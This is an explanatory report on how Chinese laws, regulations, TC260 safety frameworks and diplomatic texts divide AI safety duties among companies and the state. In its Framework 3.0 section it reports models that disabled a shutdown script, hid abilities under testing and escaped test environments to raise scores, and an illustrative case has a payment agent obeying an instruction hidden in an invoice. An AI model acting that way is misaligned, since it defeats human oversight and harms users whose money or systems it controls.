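# The Chinese state's official position on company responsibility for AI safety

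## What "main responsibility" means and which documents say it

The Chinese state holds companies responsible for the safety of the artificial intelligence (AI) they build and run, while the Communist Party and the government lead, write the rules and check that companies follow them. No single document sets out this position. China still has no general AI law, although the national legislature put one on its work plans for both 2025 and 2026, according to *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, from the law-firm guide Legal 500. Regulators have instead written separate rules for individual technologies. A standards committee has published three editions of a non-binding safety framework, and diplomats have issued statements for foreign governments. The central phrase in much of the domestic material is *zhuti zeren* (主体责任), which English texts often translate as "main responsibility".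 It means that the organisation running an activity must keep it safe and lawful, and answer for failures.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean safety or security (Sheehan 2024, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*), and in internet rules it also covers the control of unlawful content. A company required to keep its algorithm "safe" must therefore stop it from spreading banned political material, among many other things.

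### The term and its neighbours

*Zeren* means "responsibility", but *zhuti* is harder to translate. It literally means the "main body" of something. In philosophy it means the "subject", and in legal and administrative Chinese it means an entity that acts or holds rights and duties. Translators therefore use "main", "primary" or "entity" responsibility for *zhuti zeren*, and sometimes translate it word for word, as with "security subject responsibility" in GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). "Main" and "primary" are the usual choices, but they are slightly misleading because they suggest that companies have been given the largest share of responsibility. Officials mostly pair the phrase with supervisory responsibility. Whoever runs the activity bears main responsibility, and a higher authority is responsible for supervision.

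Article 3 of China's Work Safety Law pairs the main responsibility of businesses with the government's responsibility to supervise them, a pairing that is older than AI regulation. For example, a mine owner has to keep the mine's roof up, and an inspector has to check that the owner does.

Internet regulation adopted the same division of responsibility. Rules from 2000 already required online services to stop illegal content once they found it, and from about 2014 officials began to call this the platforms' main responsibility. In *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization*, Xi (2016) gave the idea the highest political backing by saying that websites should bear main responsibility for information online and government departments should strengthen supervision. Since 2017 the phrase has appeared regularly in platform rules.

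Sheehan traces the extension of "main responsibility" to algorithms back to the news app Toutiao. In a 2016 interview, Zhang Yiming, the founder of its parent company ByteDance, rejected the idea that the app needed an editor-in-chief. Within days, the Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, replied that an era of algorithms needed editors-in-chief all the more. In Sheehan's account, the Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for the decision to feature a story, but Toutiao had handed that decision to software. A rule that makes the company responsible for its algorithm gives the Party someone to hold responsible again.

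Main responsibility differs from legal liability (*falü zeren*, 法律责任). The first of the AI rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's provisions on recommendation algorithms (*互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定*, 2021), covers the two separately. Article 7 gives providers main responsibility as a standing duty to maintain certain systems and staff. Article 31, in the chapter on liability, sets penalties for breaching Article 7. A company can therefore fail in its main responsibility before anyone is harmed. Under the Civil Code, which governs compensation for victims, a platform that acts promptly on an injured user's notice generally owes no damages for what other users posted, even if the regulator penalizes it.

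Liability can also extend to far more parties. In the *Legal Daily* newspaper interview *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026), Zhang Li, a law professor in Chongqing, said that when a companion robot causes harm, its producer, seller, service provider, operator or user, or a third party, may be liable, depending on the facts. Zhang added that none of them may use the machine's "autonomous behaviour" to dilute that liability.

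The algorithm provisions distinguish main responsibility from self-regulation, though English readers may also take "companies bear the main responsibility" as a promise to let companies regulate themselves. Under Article 5, regulators only "encourage" industry associations to strengthen self-discipline (*zilü*, 自律), while under Article 7 providers "shall" carry out their main responsibility. Sheehan finds that from 2015 to 2019 the regulator left much to companies, and a committee working at its request drafted a voluntary pledge on recommendation algorithms. The regulator became more hands-on from 2020, and the binding provisions resulted from that change.

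*Xiangguan zhuti* (相关主体) means "the parties concerned", with *zhuti* in its plain sense of "actor", but in translation it can be mistaken for part of the term "main responsibility" (主体责任). Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's provisions on online content, *网络信息内容生态治理规定* (2019), counts government, companies, society and internet users all as *zhuti*. In the news report *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (Guo, 2026), experts praise new AI rules for clarifying 相关主体的法律责任, "the legal liability of the parties concerned". If that phrase is shortened to 相关主体责任, its last four characters match the term for "main responsibility", but it still means only that the parties concerned have responsibilities. It does not name companies or rank anyone, so translating it as "main responsibility" would add a policy that is not in the original.

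### Who issues the documents, and with what force

Three bodies matter most. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and has led on nearly all the AI rules. Sheehan describes it as "one organization with two nameplates" because it sits inside the Party bureaucracy but is also identified as a government agency. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) writes cybersecurity standards and issues the AI Safety Governance Framework, with editions from September of 2024, 2025 and 2026. The Foreign Ministry presents China's position abroad.

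Their texts differ greatly in legal force. Laws passed by the national legislature rank highest, followed by administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. Departmental rules (*bumen guizhang*, 部门规章) rank below both, but they bind companies. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) places the AI rules at this level or lower, among departmental rules and lesser "normative documents" under the general laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Departmental rules are easy to recognise because ministries issue them as numbered orders. The algorithm provisions are Order No. 9, and the 2026 measures on human-like AI are Order No. 21, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). TC260's Framework has no such status. Legal 500 calls it "not legally binding" but credits it with influencing later rules and standards. Diplomatic statements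 create no duties for companies under Chinese law.

| Text | Issuer | Force | "Main responsibility"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Art. 20 (added 2025) | National legislature | Law | Neither the phrase nor an equivalent; the tasks fall on the state |
| Recommendation algorithm provisions, Art. 7 (in force 2022) | CAC and three ministries or agencies | Departmental rule | Yes: for "algorithm safety" (算法安全主体责任) |
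| Deep synthesis provisions, Art. 7 (issued 2022, in force 2023) | CAC and two ministries | Departmental rule | Yes: for "information security" (信息安全主体责任) |
| Generative AI interim measures, Art. 9 (2023) | CAC and six other bodies | Departmental rule | Equivalent: the responsibility of a producer of online content |
| Human-like AI interim measures (2026) | CAC and four other bodies | Departmental rule | Yes: for the safety of the service (安全主体责任) |
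| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 (2024) | TC260 | Guidance | No main bearer: all parties assume "their respective responsibilities" |
| Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | Foreign Ministry | Diplomatic statement | Neither: responsibilities of the "parties concerned" (相关主体) |

The phrase "main responsibility" appears mostly in the documents in the middle of the table. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, the only provision on AI in a national law, commits the state to supporting innovation and strengthening ethics, risk prevention and supervision, but Legal 500 notes that it contains no detailed compliance duties. Companies' specific duties on AI safety therefore come largely from rules that the CAC and its partner ministries wrote and can change without a vote in the legislature.

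### The responsibility articles in the binding rules

Article 7 of the algorithm provisions became the pattern. A provider must carry out its main responsibility for algorithm safety by setting up management systems and technical measures for:

- reviewing how its algorithms work, and their ethics
- registering users and checking what they publish
- protecting data and personal information
- countering telecom and online fraud
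- assessing and monitoring safety, and responding to incidents

The provider must also publish its rules for algorithmic recommendation and employ specialist staff in proportion to the size of the service. Article 8 requires providers to audit their models regularly and bars them from using models that induce addiction or excessive spending. Article 9 requires a provider that discovers illegal information to stop transmitting it at once, keep records and report to the authorities. The provisions cover any algorithm that pushes, ranks, filters or generates information for users, not only AI, and Sheehan notes that the words "artificial intelligence" never appear in them.

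The CAC and two ministries followed in November 2022 with provisions on "deep synthesis", the official term for using AI to generate or alter text, images, sound and video. Article 7 repeats most of the list, but the service provider's main responsibility is now for information security. The provisions also add rules for "technical supporters", companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service. Supporters have duties too, including security assessments and filings with the CAC in certain cases, but the provisions assign "main responsibility" to the company that provides the service to the public.

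The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, drop the phrase "main responsibility" but arguably require more. Article 9 gives a provider the responsibility of a *producer* of online content and, where personal information is involved, that of a processor of personal information. Older internet rules distinguished producers from platforms. The 2019 content provisions have a separate chapter for producers, which obliges them to obey the law and not to harm national or public interests, while platforms manage what producers post. A chatbot's operator cannot point to another author of the chatbot's answers, and the measures treat the operator as their author.

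The phrase "main responsibility" returned in the measures on human-like AI. These apply to services, such as AI companions, that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of speaking to provide "ongoing emotional interaction", according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The CAC's draft of December 2025, as reported by Zhitong Finance, would have required providers to carry out main responsibility for the safety of these services through much the same systems as in 2021, with additions such as plans for major risks. When the five issuing bodies announced the final text in April 2026, GMT8 Press listed the definition of this responsibility first among the text's main points. The measures took effect on 15 July.

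A duty of this kind is clear only if the rules make clear who bears it. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the newest measures leave the position of the regulated party unsettled, and propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. Suppose one firm licenses a companion model to another, which sells it inside a toy. Both firms have some control over what the toy tells a child, so the term "the provider" doesn't describe them well. The earlier deep synthesis provisions had a separate term for the firm that supplies the technology.

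### The 2018 formula and Zhuang Rongwen's article

A general scheme for governing the internet underlies the individual rules. Xi Jinping set it out at a conference in April 2018. The authorities never released the full speech, as DigiChina's *Xi Jinping’s April 20 Speech* (2018) notes, but official media have quoted its central sentence ever since. That sentence calls for a system of internet governance in which Party committees lead, the government manages, companies perform their duties, society supervises and internet users discipline themselves, with economic, legal and technical means used together. *源清流清乾坤朗* (2026), in the CAC's magazine *中国网信*, repeats it.

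Xi's 2016 statement named two actors, websites and government. The 2018 sentence names five and puts the Party first. For companies it uses *lüze* (履责), "perform their duties", which is looser than "main responsibility". *Zhuti* appears only in its plain sense, for the "many actors" who take part. The sentence assigns self-discipline to users rather than companies. Companies therefore have duties within a system that others direct, and binding rules specify those duties.

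Xi returned to the subject in November 2025, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. According to *中国网信*, he told officials at every level to strengthen their "political responsibility and leadership responsibility" for governing the internet, and to guide platforms and online publishers to take on "social responsibility".

A year later, the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, restated this in the regulator's terms. Zhuang signed the algorithm provisions in 2021 and is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* (Zhuang 2026), an article for the Party's leading theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, follows the order of the 2018 formula without quoting it. The CAC republished the article on 1 December 2026. Party leadership comes first, then coordination among departments, then platforms, whose main responsibility the authorities must enforce,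 and finally social organisations and ordinary users. Zhuang calls platforms the first gate of governance and complains that some still put traffic before responsibility.

In the passage on new technology, Zhuang goes further and wants the authorities to hold platforms to their main responsibility for *technical safety* (技术安全主体责任), within a system of filing, assessment, monitoring and response. The risks include deepfakes, poisoned training data, criminal use of AI agents, and loss of control over technology. Zhuang also writes that governance now extends from information to data, algorithms, large models and agents. But the article is about the health of the online environment, and it places the duty on "websites and platforms". It is good evidence that the CAC intends to extend its platform doctrine to AI services, but much weaker evidence that the doctrine would cover a laboratory that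 trains a powerful model without offering it to anyone.

Zhuang's legislative plans include a revision of the Measures on Internet Information Services, the State Council regulation that in 2000 first required online services to police content. According to *中国网信*, the published draft would strengthen platforms' main responsibility in a regulation that ranks one level above the CAC's own AI rules.

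## How the safety frameworks divide duties among developers, providers and users

The CAC's rules put "main responsibility" on companies that serve the public, so it mostly doesn't apply to companies that only train models for others to build on. Since 2024, TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework has covered those companies too, describing what everyone from model developers to chatbot users should do for safety.

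### Version 1.0: four lists of guidelines

Principle 1.3 of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) calls for developers, service providers and users to "assume their respective responsibilities for AI safety". It adds government oversight, industry self-regulation and public scrutiny as outside checks. It does not specify which of the three groups is responsible first when something goes wrong. More detailed guidelines, 35 in total, appear in four lists at the end of the document.

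| Addressed to | Items | Main duties | Who receives information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of models and algorithms | 10 | Ethics review, lawful data, secure training, alignment with human values, version control, testing | Providers and users: limits, precautions and prohibited uses |
| Service providers | 10 | Explaining the product, monitoring risks, preparing for faults and attacks, protecting users from harm | Users: explanations. Authorities: incidents and vulnerabilities |
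| Users in key sectors, such as government, critical infrastructure and health | 9 | Assessing risks before adoption, auditing systems, limiting access to data, keeping humans in control | No one named |
| General users | 6 | Choosing reputable providers, reading the terms, guarding personal data, protecting minors from overuse | No one named |

Developers should run safety tests regularly. Before each test, they should set its aims and scope and build test data that cover all kinds of uses. Afterwards, they should write a detailed report that analyses the problems and proposes improvements. They should also assess how well the product withstands outside interference, and tell providers and users which settings it suits and what they must not do with it.

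The provider should review the "responsibility statements provided by developers", so that responsibility can be traced even when one AI model runs inside another. Once the service is running, the provider should monitor it in real time and promptly report safety incidents and vulnerabilities to the authorities.

This chain of duties has gaps. The developers' guidelines don't include writing the responsibility statement that providers are supposed to review. They also don't specify who should receive the test report, so a developer could follow all ten guidelines without sharing it. Only providers have a guideline about reporting to the authorities. Developers have none, even for a dangerous flaw they find before anyone has built a service on the model. Elsewhere in the document, TC260 proposes that the authorities, developers and providers together set up a mechanism for reporting and sharing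 information about threats.

Framework 1.0 gives a hospital or power company that uses AI a clearer duty to stay in control of the system than it gives the developer that trained it. Its plainest instruction to keep AI under human control is in a list for users. It tells organisations in key sectors to make sure that AI operates with human authorisation, and to be able to switch quickly to manual methods after an accident. Developers have the vaguer task of producing alignment algorithms that keep "value and ethical risks" controllable. The framework also says providers should use consent forms and service agreements to support users in taking on "responsibilities of supervision and control", which could in practice shift some of the monitoring from the company to its customers.

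TC260 also suggested that the state register AI systems that exceed a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity or are used in specific industries, and require safety protection for them from design through maintenance. Under the capacity threshold, a developer would have duties because of what its system can do, whether or not the public uses it. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), a law firm's summary, interprets the proposal as narrowing state control. It says existing rules require the authorities to assess and approve all AI systems, while the proposal would cover only those above the threshold or in the chosen industries. TC260 did not specify the threshold or the industries.

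### Version 2.0: stages and grades

A year later, on 15 September 2025, TC260 replaced the four lists with version 2.0. Its guidelines are organized by the stages of an AI system's life cycle instead of by the people involved, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* from SESEC, a project that posts a European standards expert to China. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports more than 30 measures across research and development, deployment, operation and use. For example, checking third-party tools for vulnerabilities belongs to deployment, and keeping logs belongs to operation.

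Geopolitechs slightly overstates the change between versions when it calls 1.0 a "declaration" and 2.0 an "instruction manual". One of its examples of the new detail, a mechanism for rolling a product back to an earlier version, already appeared in 1.0's guidance for developers.

Arranging duties by stage, as 2.0 does, matters most for firms that do more than one job. Under 1.0, a company that retrained someone else's model and sold the result could argue that it was only a service provider. Under 2.0, that company is doing research and development while it retrains the model, so the guidelines for that stage presumably apply to it. But if two firms deploy a system together, a list of deployment measures doesn't establish which one should have checked the tools. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) reports that TC260 still stresses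 clear responsibilities for developers, service providers and others in 2.0.

Version 2.0 also grades risks, whereas 1.0 only suggested grading systems. SESEC lists five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates. The same model could carry a low risk in a tool that suggests recipes and a high risk in one that controls trains, so the firm running the trains should do more to manage the risk.

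Framework 2.0 leaves the extent of the added duties to later standards and calls on each sector's regulators to adapt the grades to their own field. Ten days after its release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025).

Sheehan and Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, see version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open models. A developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. TC260 warned that defects in such a model can spread to everything built on it, and that criminals could more easily train "malicious models". Version 1.0 had mentioned defects that spread when companies reuse a model, but not open weights. As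 a countermeasure, TC260 wrote only that "the assessment of security flaws propagation" from foundation and open-source models "should be strengthened", without saying who should do the assessing. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying, and it barely addresses how duties are divided.

TC260 was more concrete about loss of control. Version 1.0 had listed the possibility that AI might seize control from humans under ethics, as a risk for "the future". Version 2.0 has an appendix on trustworthy AI that puts human control first and says people should keep the final decision at critical stages. It also suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" to stop a system at once in extreme situations. Someone has to build these features, so version 2.0 gives developers and providers more to do than 1.0 did.

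Sheehan and Singer conclude that the Framework is aimed mainly at a domestic audience, although both versions came with an official English translation and TC260 wrote the first to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative. TC260 published version 2.0 at the CAC's annual cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later. Within four months of publishing version 1.0, it had also drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to implement that version, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect by October 2025. On this reading, the Framework gives companies advance notice of future standards and perhaps regulations.

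That seems right for labelling, but labelling also served the authorities' oldest concern, control of politically sensitive content. Sheehan and Singer themselves write that this concern has driven China's binding AI rules, and they leave open how the Party ranks the nearly thirty risks in 2.0. Guidance on circuit breakers may take much longer to become a standard than guidance on labelling.

### Version 3.0: agents, sandboxes and loss of control

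TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 worked on it under the CAC's guidance with research institutes, companies and the CAC's data and technology support centre. Companies were also involved in version 2.0, where Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgments. Some of the firms that the guidelines address therefore help draft them.

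The opening principles of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) include a call to 压实相关主体安全责任, or ensure that the parties concerned fulfill their safety responsibilities. The verb *yashi* (压实) literally means to press something down firmly, and officials use it to mean making sure people carry out their duties. The "parties concerned" (*xiangguan zhuti*) include more than companies. The English text of version 1.0 similarly called on all parties to "fully shoulder their responsibilities". Principle 1.3 again covers developers, service providers and users, with the same three outside checks as in 2024.

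央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state television report on the national radio's website, says the Framework promotes five things: government oversight, companies' main responsibility (企业主责), industry self-regulation, public scrutiny and international cooperation. Companies' main responsibility is not among the checks in principle 1.3. According to the report, government departments concentrate on rules, standards, monitoring and assessment, while companies build safety requirements into every step of a product's life, from design to withdrawal. This account follows the CAC's usual doctrine and is a fair guide to how officials want companies to read 3.0, but the principles themselves divide responsibility more evenly.

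The guidelines keep the life-cycle order of version 2.0, with one set each for developing models, building and deploying applications, operating them, and using them.

The biggest addition concerns agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with software tools and do not only answer questions. TC260 groups their risks under four headings:

- identity and permissions, for instance an agent with more access than it needs
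- reasoning and planning, where an attacker may hijack the agent's goal
- the tools and services the agent calls on, which someone may have tampered with
- memory, which others may steal or contaminate

A separate appendix sets out a risk management framework for agents. It takes up about nine pages in the Chinese text, as much as the guidelines for all four stages combined.

Principle 1.5, which had no counterpart in 1.0, is about preventing loss of control. It calls for action against prominent risks such as agents behaving uncontrollably, and for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI always remains under human control. Only the state can pass laws, and it would need to organise much of the rest. The principle gives no specific task to the laboratories that develop the models.

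TC260 no longer treats the problem as distant. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script and kept working, hid their abilities when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to raise their scores. The preface also warns that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, possibly beyond what humans can foresee and control.

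TC260 commits to less on the most extreme dangers. The principles call for actively studying consensus norms for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI, but companies can't comply with norms that are still being studied. The passage does put catastrophic risk on the official agenda, and principle 1.1 adds human survival to the interests that call for timely measures, which in 1.0 were national security, the public interest and individual rights. Neither passage specifies what capability would be too dangerous for a developer to release.

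Principle 1.1 also promotes regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a new product under a regulator's supervision and with limits on the possible damage. These are meant to leave room for making and correcting mistakes. This softens the call for firmer company responsibility, though the principle doesn't specify how leniently a company would be treated if its experiment hurt someone.

### An illustrative case: an agent built on another firm's open model

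Suppose a developer publishes an open model. A second company uses it to build an agent that pays invoices for small businesses, and gives the agent full access to customers' bank accounts. A fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice, the agent obeys it, and a shop loses its savings.

Under Framework 1.0, the developer should have tested the model, including how well it withstands outside interference, and passed on suitable warnings. The second company, as the service provider, should have reviewed the developer's responsibility statement, assessed how well the agent would resist an attack, told the shop about the agent's limits and monitored it for problems in real time. It should also promptly report the theft to the authorities. The shop, as a general user, should have read the terms and kept its expectations realistic. A hospital using the same agent would have had to do much more,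 including supervising the agent and not relying on it completely.

This arrangement is harder to apply to open models, because the second company can download the model without signing a contract with the developer or contacting it at all. If the developer published no responsibility statement, the second company has nothing to review, and Framework 1.0 does not say whether it should use the model anyway.

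Under 3.0, the guidelines on developing models apply to the developer, those on deployment and operation to the second company, and those on use to the shop. The appendix on agents is also relevant. TC260's list of risks includes malicious instructions in the input, a hijacked goal and an agent with too much authority, which comes close to describing the theft in advance. The second company could therefore hardly argue that nobody had foreseen it. It also chose to give the agent full access to the accounts, so it is responsible for that part of the failure regardless of the model's quality.

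The developer's share is harder to judge. TC260 acknowledges in 3.0 that others can remove or weaken an open model's safety mechanisms, and that no one can repair every copy at once. If the second company stripped out the safeguards while retraining the model, most of the blame would seem to belong there. If the model was easy to hijack from the start, the developer's testing comes into question. Even a developer that fixes the flaw the next morning depends on the second company to install the new version. (Closed models have a different weakness in TC260's account: the vendor alone designs the safeguards, and outsiders struggle to audit them.)

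The guidelines of 1.0 and the principles of 3.0 contain no rule on who must pay compensation, which is governed by the Civil Code and other laws. TC260 lists unclear responsibility among the risks of robots and other AI with a body, because it may leave no basis for holding anyone to account after an accident.

### Guidance as a yardstick

The Framework is not binding, so the developer in the example could have skipped every test without legally breaching it. State television raised this with Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, two days after 3.0 came out. In the interview, carried in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen accepts the point but says the Framework is a yardstick (标尺) that regulators can use to measure companies, so companies should meet it first. Wen adds that firms that follow it voluntarily will earn more trust from consumers.

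The first argument has some force because the binding rules are so general. The algorithm provisions, for example, require companies to have systems for assessing safety, but an inspector still has to decide whether a particular company's system is good enough. The Framework already describes what testing should involve, so a company could show the inspector that it had followed that description, and would have to explain why if it had not.

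But Wen describes what regulators *can* do, and the answer gives no example of one that has done it. The English version, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), likewise says that regulators "may follow this guideline". Wen is also a scholar explaining the document, and the explanation does not bind the CAC. To punish a company, a regulator would still need a binding rule that the company had broken. Many of the guidelines are also too vague to be much use for judging compliance. For example, two inspectors could easily disagree about whether a developer's test data covered "all kinds of application scenarios".

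The argument from trust is weaker still for developers. Consumers can see whether an app explains its limits, but not whether the developer tested the underlying model properly, particularly if the app doesn't name the developer. The yardstick works best on companies that the CAC already supervises under its binding rules. A laboratory that trains a powerful model but offers no public service faces the least pressure from it, although some of the most serious risks in 3.0 originate in the model.

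## What China's international statements and industry pledges ask of companies

Abroad, Chinese officials mostly describe AI safety as work that countries should share. They seldom mention companies, and when they do, they usually just invite them to take part. Chinese companies have made more specific promises since December 2024, though a state research institute organised the pledges they signed.

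### The Initiative of 2023 and the Action Plan of 2025

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of overseas investment. China's ambassador forwarded it to the UN Secretary-General the following week, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) mentions companies once, in a list of groups welcome to help govern AI that also includes international organizations and research institutes.

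One sentence of the Initiative assigns safety work to "R&D entities", which could be companies, universities or state laboratories. It says they should make AI more explainable and predictable, use more accurate data, keep AI under human control, and build technology that others can review, monitor and trace. The preceding sentence calls for a risk-based testing system and stricter management of riskier AI, but its subject is only "we", so it doesn't specify who should check that developers keep AI under control.

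The Initiative's demands on governments are mostly about how they treat each other. It asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent with military AI, and it opposes blocking other countries' AI development and disrupting supply chains. The closest it comes to a rule for business is that "we" should obey other countries' laws when providing them with AI products and services, most of which come from companies. It says only that "we" should clarify the responsibilities of "entities related to AI", without specifying what those responsibilities are.

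The World AI Conference in Shanghai published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Clause 10 of the plan's 13 clauses is about safety and covers risk assessment, testing, graded management, emergency response, data security and ways of tracing AI services to prevent misuse. Every sentence in the clause starts with "we need to". The term "R&D entities" no longer appears, so even the duty to make AI interpretable now applies to everyone.

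Other clauses are clearer about who should act. The public sector should lead in using reliable AI, and the safety of AI in public services should be assessed regularly, though the clause doesn't specify by whom. Leading AI countries should help others, for instance by building platforms through which countries recognise each other's safety assessments. Industry should help write technical standards faster. The plan also encourages AI companies from different countries to talk, learn from each other and cooperate on ethics and safety.

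Even the demands on governments may have little effect. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, points out in its *Special Edition* (2025) that the plan came from the conference rather than directly from the central government, and that no government body has publicly taken charge of carrying it out.

### Xi's address and the Chair's Statement of 2026

Xi gave the conference's keynote for the first time on 17 July 2026. The second of four points in his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), is to strengthen risk awareness and keep AI "secure and controllable". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI always stays under human control. TC260 used almost the same wording two months later in Framework 3.0.

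Xi assigned no duty to companies. The official English text mentions businesses only as beneficiaries of AI. The Chinese text describes an ecosystem in which all kinds of *zhuti* (again in the plain sense of "actors") thrive together.

The speech may still matter to companies, because Chinese regulators take their direction from Xi. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says it contains Xi's first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI, but doubts that China's leaders mean quite what foreign safety researchers mean by the term. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies may release, though the speech mentions neither.

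The conference's closing document makes the plainest safety demand on companies of any international text discussed here. Clause 8 of Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) tells "global leading AI enterprises" to be prudent in research and development, equip large language models with the necessary guardrails and deploy frontier models safely. As a chair's statement, it binds no one. The clause opens with the threat that frontier models pose to banks, power grids and telecoms, and the conference took place during a dispute between China and the United States over this threat. "Global leading" enterprises may well mean American companies at least as much as Chinese ones.

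Clause 9 is even vaguer. It states that AI agents "must operate with clearly defined decision-making authority", but not whether the developer or the deploying company should define it. In *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* (Yao, 2026), an article for the state news agency Xinhua, Fudan University scholar Yao Xu sees these clauses as a move from general principles to concrete objects. Yao lists the guardrails without mentioning that companies are supposed to install them.

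| Safety task | Initiative (2023) | Action Plan (2025) | Chair's Statement (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing and testing for risk | "We" | "We" | "We", for monitoring and warning only |
| Graded management | "We" | "We" | "We" |
| Explainability | R&D entities | "We" | Not mentioned |
| Human control | R&D entities | Only "controllability", as a general aim | "We" |
| Guardrails for large language models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Global leading AI enterprises" |

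### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the 2025 conference, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Its purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

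The Chair's Statement emphasizes helping developing countries build and govern AI, and lists respect for national sovereignty among WAICO's principles. WAICO's members are states. Neither description gives it power to inspect companies or hear complaints about them.

WAICO could affect companies indirectly if it set standards. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society thinks China intends the organisation to compete with the UN over standards, but finds that its actual agenda is training, computing power and data for poorer countries. No major Western democracy signed, so the American companies that clause 8 seems to be aimed at are outside WAICO's reach anyway.

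### What companies have promised

The pledges began with China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Seventeen companies signed first, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu, DeepSeek and two state-owned telecom operators. They made six commitments:

- to appoint a leader and a team for AI safety, and manage risks throughout development and deployment
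- to test models by red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, before every release or update
- to protect training data and users' data
- to secure the hardware and software that AI runs on
- to publish what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it may carry
- to research the safety of frontier uses such as agents and robots

The promise to red-team goes beyond the law. China's rules on frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government, according to Zhang Linghan, a law professor quoted in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), from the translation newsletter ChinAI.

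The commitments leave companies a lot of discretion, however. Each company sets its own "realistic" baseline for risk, and none of the six commitments specifies a test result that should stop a release. Companies are asked to focus their tests of large models on reasoning and on performance in fields such as medicine and finance, and the text doesn't mention weapons.

AI companies that signed a pledge at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 agreed to identify red lines and plan what to do if a model crossed them. The Chinese industry pledge does not include this commitment, though Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, finds many similarities between the two pledges, including some identical wording. Singer suggests that the Chinese government wanted AI to boost the economy and saw red lines as too restrictive. Zhipu was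 the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul.

In July 2025 the pledge gained a new sponsor, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of research institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) added a seventh commitment, to join international discussions and share experience of managing risk.

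CnAISDA also rewrote the sixth commitment, which now includes preventing risks in "frontier fields" and assessing how people might abuse AI there. Concordia AI notes that the text does not define these risks and no longer mentions agents or robots. The 2025 version is stronger on misuse, but it is weaker on loss of control because it omits the "uncontrollable elements" that the 2024 version listed among the things to assess.

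### Evidence of follow-through

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state institute that organised both pledges, said in July 2025 that it would implement them through disclosure and test verification. For disclosure, it began collecting examples in March 2025 and by July had published short summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI found the summaries generic and uninformative about individual companies.

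CAICT's testing is more substantial. In July 2025 it released safety results for 15 models from three signatories, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. ChinAI reports that CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", its mildest grade. CAICT also found that one Chinese reasoning model gave harmful answers 200% more often when testers tried to induce them.

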